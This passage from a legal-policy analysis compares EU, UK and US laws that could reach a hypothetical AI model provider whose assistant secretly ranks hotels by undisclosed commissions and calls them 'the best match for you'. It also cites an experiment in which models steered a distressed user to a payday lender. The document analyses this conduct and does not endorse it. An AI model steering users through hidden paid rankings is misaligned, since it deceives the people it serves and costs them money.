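- Provider A would need consent to combine personal data from its assistant with data from its other services, such as email. The Commission has already discussed with gatekeepers how this applies to training AI models.
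- It could not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies, and would have to rank on "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions". The DMA's definition of ranking mentions virtual assistants and applies even when they give only one result.
- It could not evade these duties through interface design or behavioural techniques, for instance by making a refusal unreasonably difficult.

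The ranking rule is the most interesting because it might reach the partner hotels, which Google Shopping does not obviously cover since Provider A doesn't own them. The DMA's requirement of transparent and fair conditions is not expressly limited to a gatekeeper's own services. Provider A would argue that this requirement only supplements the ban on self-preferencing, and that any hotel can join the scheme on equal terms. Even if equal terms made the ranking non-discriminatory, it would hardly be transparent while the payments were secret. The rule on evasion protects the DMA's other duties but does not prohibit manipulation in general.

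The DMA already applies to AI that is part of a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search. The separate Gemini app is not a designated service.

A gatekeeper designated under the Digital Markets Act has six months to comply. Enforcement has been fairly quick. The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined both in April 2025. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. In its review of the Act, the Commission argues that competition cases would have taken significantly longer to produce the same benefits, if they could have produced them at all.

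### Opening Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission used the DMA to make it easier for people to choose an assistant other than Google's. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes two binding decisions. From July 2027, Android users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice and have it act inside their apps. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that offer search, at a price set by a formula. The procedure only specifies what Google must do, so it cannot lead to a fine.

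*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a July 2026 working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the draft Android measures substantive and well targeted. The final version is more lenient. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that Google may restrict five of the features to assistants that pass a certification scheme Google itself will run.

The DMA also has drawbacks for users. Google and Apple say that opening their systems endangers privacy, and in June Apple announced that it would not launch its new Siri assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the DMA. BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) cites experts who agreed that outside access could be dangerous, though some doubted that privacy was Google's main concern.

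Suppose Provider A owed its 60% share to preinstallation on phones. Measures like these would make it easier for users who already wanted to leave to do so, but they wouldn't help a user who trusts the assistant's hotel advice. Even if that user switched, the rival might take secret commissions too.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that mentions manipulation by AI systems directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

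Provider A's concealment could satisfy most of this, but the harm is probably too small. A traveller who overpays by €15 has a legitimate complaint but has not suffered significant harm. The authority could point out that the Act also covers significant harm to a "group of persons", and that users together lose €18 million a year. If courts accepted that argument, the ban would cover many small overcharges by large companies, which seems more than its drafters intended. A recital says that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

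The ban better suits cases like the payday loans in Maier and colleagues' experiment, where models recommended a lender to a user in financial distress. One bad loan can do serious damage. A companion rule bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, though it also requires significant harm.

National authorities enforce the bans, and the Commission's AI Office can supervise an assistant when one company develops both it and the underlying model. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

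### Data protection law as a supporting route

The Facebook judgment allows competition authorities to treat a breach of data protection law as evidence of an abuse, but privacy regulators can also enforce that law directly. They do not have to prove dominance, and they can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In cross-border cases, the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU office takes the lead, so the outcome can depend on one busy authority.

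The GDPR gives everyone the right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. If Provider A learned from old conversations when a user was likely to stop comparing prices, the user might be able to use this right to stop the practice, but would first have to know about it.

### The UK's two powers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces both competition and consumer law, so it can choose between them more easily than most authorities. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 strengthened its powers in both fields.

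Under the competition part, the CMA can give a large company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. It must first find that the company has a position of strategic significance and substantial, entrenched market power in that activity, assessing market power over at least the next five years. It can then set conduct requirements for the company. One permitted purpose of these requirements is to ensure that users can trust and understand the service, so the CMA could require Provider A to keep commissions out of its rankings without deciding whether an answer is a "trading condition". The five-year forecast would be difficult because market shares moved so fast in 2026.

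The CMA gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. The designation included AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank search results fairly.

Consumer law looks like the more promising UK route for the hotel scheme. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law without going to court, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Misleading omissions are unlawful, including failing to reveal that a message has a commercial purpose. The CMA published a report on agentic AI and consumers in March 2026, so it is already looking at assistants as a consumer issue. It would not need to show that Provider A had market power, let alone that this power was entrenched.

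### Why US antitrust law does not reach exploitation

Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, meaning the acquisition or protection of monopoly power by improper means. It does not stop a lawful monopolist from treating its customers badly. The Supreme Court explained why in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which a New York law firm complained that Verizon gave rival phone companies poor access to its network. The Court called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system" because the prospect of monopoly profits encourages companies to take risks and innovate.

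The case was about excluding rivals, so the remark about prices was not strictly necessary to the result, but US courts follow it. Deception can still support a monopolisation claim if it helps keep rivals out. In the 2001 Microsoft case, an appeals court held Microsoft liable for misleading software developers about its programming tools, because this protected Windows from competition. Provider A's secret commissions, however, harm travellers but do little to exclude other assistants.

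The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would instead use section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by companies of any size. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. A loss of €15 on each of 1.2 million bookings fits that description far better than it fits the AI Act's "significant harm".

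The FTC's case against LendEDU is a close precedent. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told readers that its rankings were objective and unaffected by payments. The FTC alleged that it sold higher positions to lenders, and LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000. Provider A's phrase "the best match for you" is a less explicit promise of impartiality, but a reasonable traveller could well understand it the same way.

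The FTC has already used its consumer protection powers to investigate OpenAI, in a case that became public in July 2023, over its handling of personal data and false statements that ChatGPT had made about people. Those subjects differ from paid recommendations, but the FTC would rely on the same powers against Provider A.

The weakness of section 5 of the FTC Act is that the FTC has limited power to penalize companies or win refunds for consumers under it. A first breach usually leads to an order, and the FTC can seek large civil penalties only if the company breaks that order or a specific rule. In 2021 the Supreme Court also removed the legal route that the FTC had most often used to win refunds.

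### The routes compared

| Law | Does it cover the hotel scheme? | What the authority must prove | Enforcer | Speed | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 102 | Possibly, as an unfair trading condition | Dominance, harm, lack of justification | Commission, national competition authorities | Often five years or more | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Consumer law (EU) | Yes, while the payments are hidden | Payment for ranking, no clear disclosure | National consumer authorities | Varies by country | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in joint cases |
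| DMA | Possibly, but no assistant is designated | Breach of a listed duty | Commission | About a year in the first cases | 10%, or 20% for repeats |
| DSA | Mostly indirectly | Failure to assess risks or disclose advertising | Commission, for the largest services | Two years in the X case | 6% |
| AI Act | Probably not | Manipulation and significant harm | National authorities, AI Office | No settled pattern | 7% or €35 million |
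| GDPR | Only the use of personal data | Unlawful processing | Privacy regulators | Often slow across borders | 4% or €20 million |
| Consumer law (UK) | Yes, probably | Misleading statement or omission | CMA | No court case needed first | 10% |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Yes, probably | Deception, or substantial injury | FTC | Quicker if the company settles | Usually none for a first breach |

The differences in the last column are larger than they look, because EU consumer law bases the maximum fine only on turnover in the countries concerned. Suppose Provider A has a worldwide turnover of €5 billion, of which €1 billion comes from the EU. The maximum fine would be €500 million under Article 102 and €350 million under the AI Act, but a country that set its maximum at 4%, the lowest allowed, could impose no more than €40 million in a joint consumer case. If Provider A expects a 20% chance of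 getting caught, as assumed earlier, only a fine above €360 million would deter it.

These are maximums, and actual fines are often much lower. Consumer authorities may also have a better chance of catching Provider A because they have less to prove. If so, a smaller fine would be enough to deter it.

### Punishing the same conduct twice

An authority can sometimes apply more than one law to the same conduct. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, but the Court of Justice allowed exceptions in *bpost* (2022).

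Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million for a discount system it considered discriminatory. The competition authority then fined bpost about €37 million for abuse of dominance over the same discounts, before a court annulled the first fine. The Court of Justice held that two sets of proceedings about identical facts are permissible if they serve different legitimate aims and the law makes clear in advance that both may follow. The authorities must also coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties must not be excessive.

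The Court applied the same reasoning to a consumer case in 2023. Italy had fined Volkswagen €5 million for misleading car buyers about emissions, and Germany later fined it €1 billion over the same cheating software. The two authorities had not coordinated, and the Court indicated that the Italian fine could not stand if both fines concerned the same facts.

A consumer authority could therefore fine Provider A for concealing the commissions, and the Commission could later fine it for imposing slanted advice on its users. The aims differ, since consumer law protects people's decisions and competition law deals with the misuse of market power. But both cases would rely on the same audit, contracts and answers, so a court might well decide that the facts were identical. The authorities would be wise to contact each other at the start, share evidence, and deduct the first fine from the second.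 An order to change the ranking system raises much less of a problem than a second fine because it is not a punishment.

### What competition law adds

Article 102 does not depend on how lawmakers classified a service years earlier, so no one has to decide whether an assistant is a platform, a search engine or a virtual assistant. The Commission values this flexibility even when a newer law is available. Hausfeld reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said parts of the case about Google's use of publishers' content "could have worked" under the DMA, but that ordinary competition law was "much more effective". The DMA review also mentions competition law as an option for new practices.

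Article 102's open wording can also help with the remedy. The consumer law annex is about disclosure, while an order under Article 102 can require Provider A to keep payment information out of the system that chooses hotels.

Damages claims are a more mixed advantage. National courts cannot contradict a Commission decision that a company broke competition law, so users who sued afterwards would have to prove only that they lost money and how much. Few users would sue alone over €15, so they would need to sue together. The EU directive on collective claims covers consumer law, the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA, but not Article 102. A collective competition claim therefore depends on national law, and such claims are much easier to bring in the Netherlands and Portugal than elsewhere.

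Article 102's greatest weakness is that it requires proof of dominance. No other route in the table requires this, and it would be the hardest point to prove against today's providers. An authority relying on Article 102 also could not act against the rival with a 10% share, even if that rival ran an identical scheme, whereas a consumer authority could pursue both providers.

Competition law's other weakness is delay, but a faster law is not always better for users. Suppose a consumer case takes two years and leads to a label, while a competition case takes five years and ends the slant completely. In the book experiment, warnings and labels removed about 14% of the chatbot's extra influence. If the label worked equally well on travellers, it would cut users' losses from €18 million to about €15.5 million a year.

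| Over ten years | Losses to users |
|---|---|
| No action | €180 million |
| Label after two years | about €160 million |
| Slant ends after five years | €90 million |
| Label after two years, slant ends after five | about €83 million |

The competition case might fail, and users would then lose the full €180 million. On these figures, it is still the better choice on its own if its chance of success is above about 22%. The comparison would change if the consumer authority could also obtain an order against the slant, since users would lose only €36 million.
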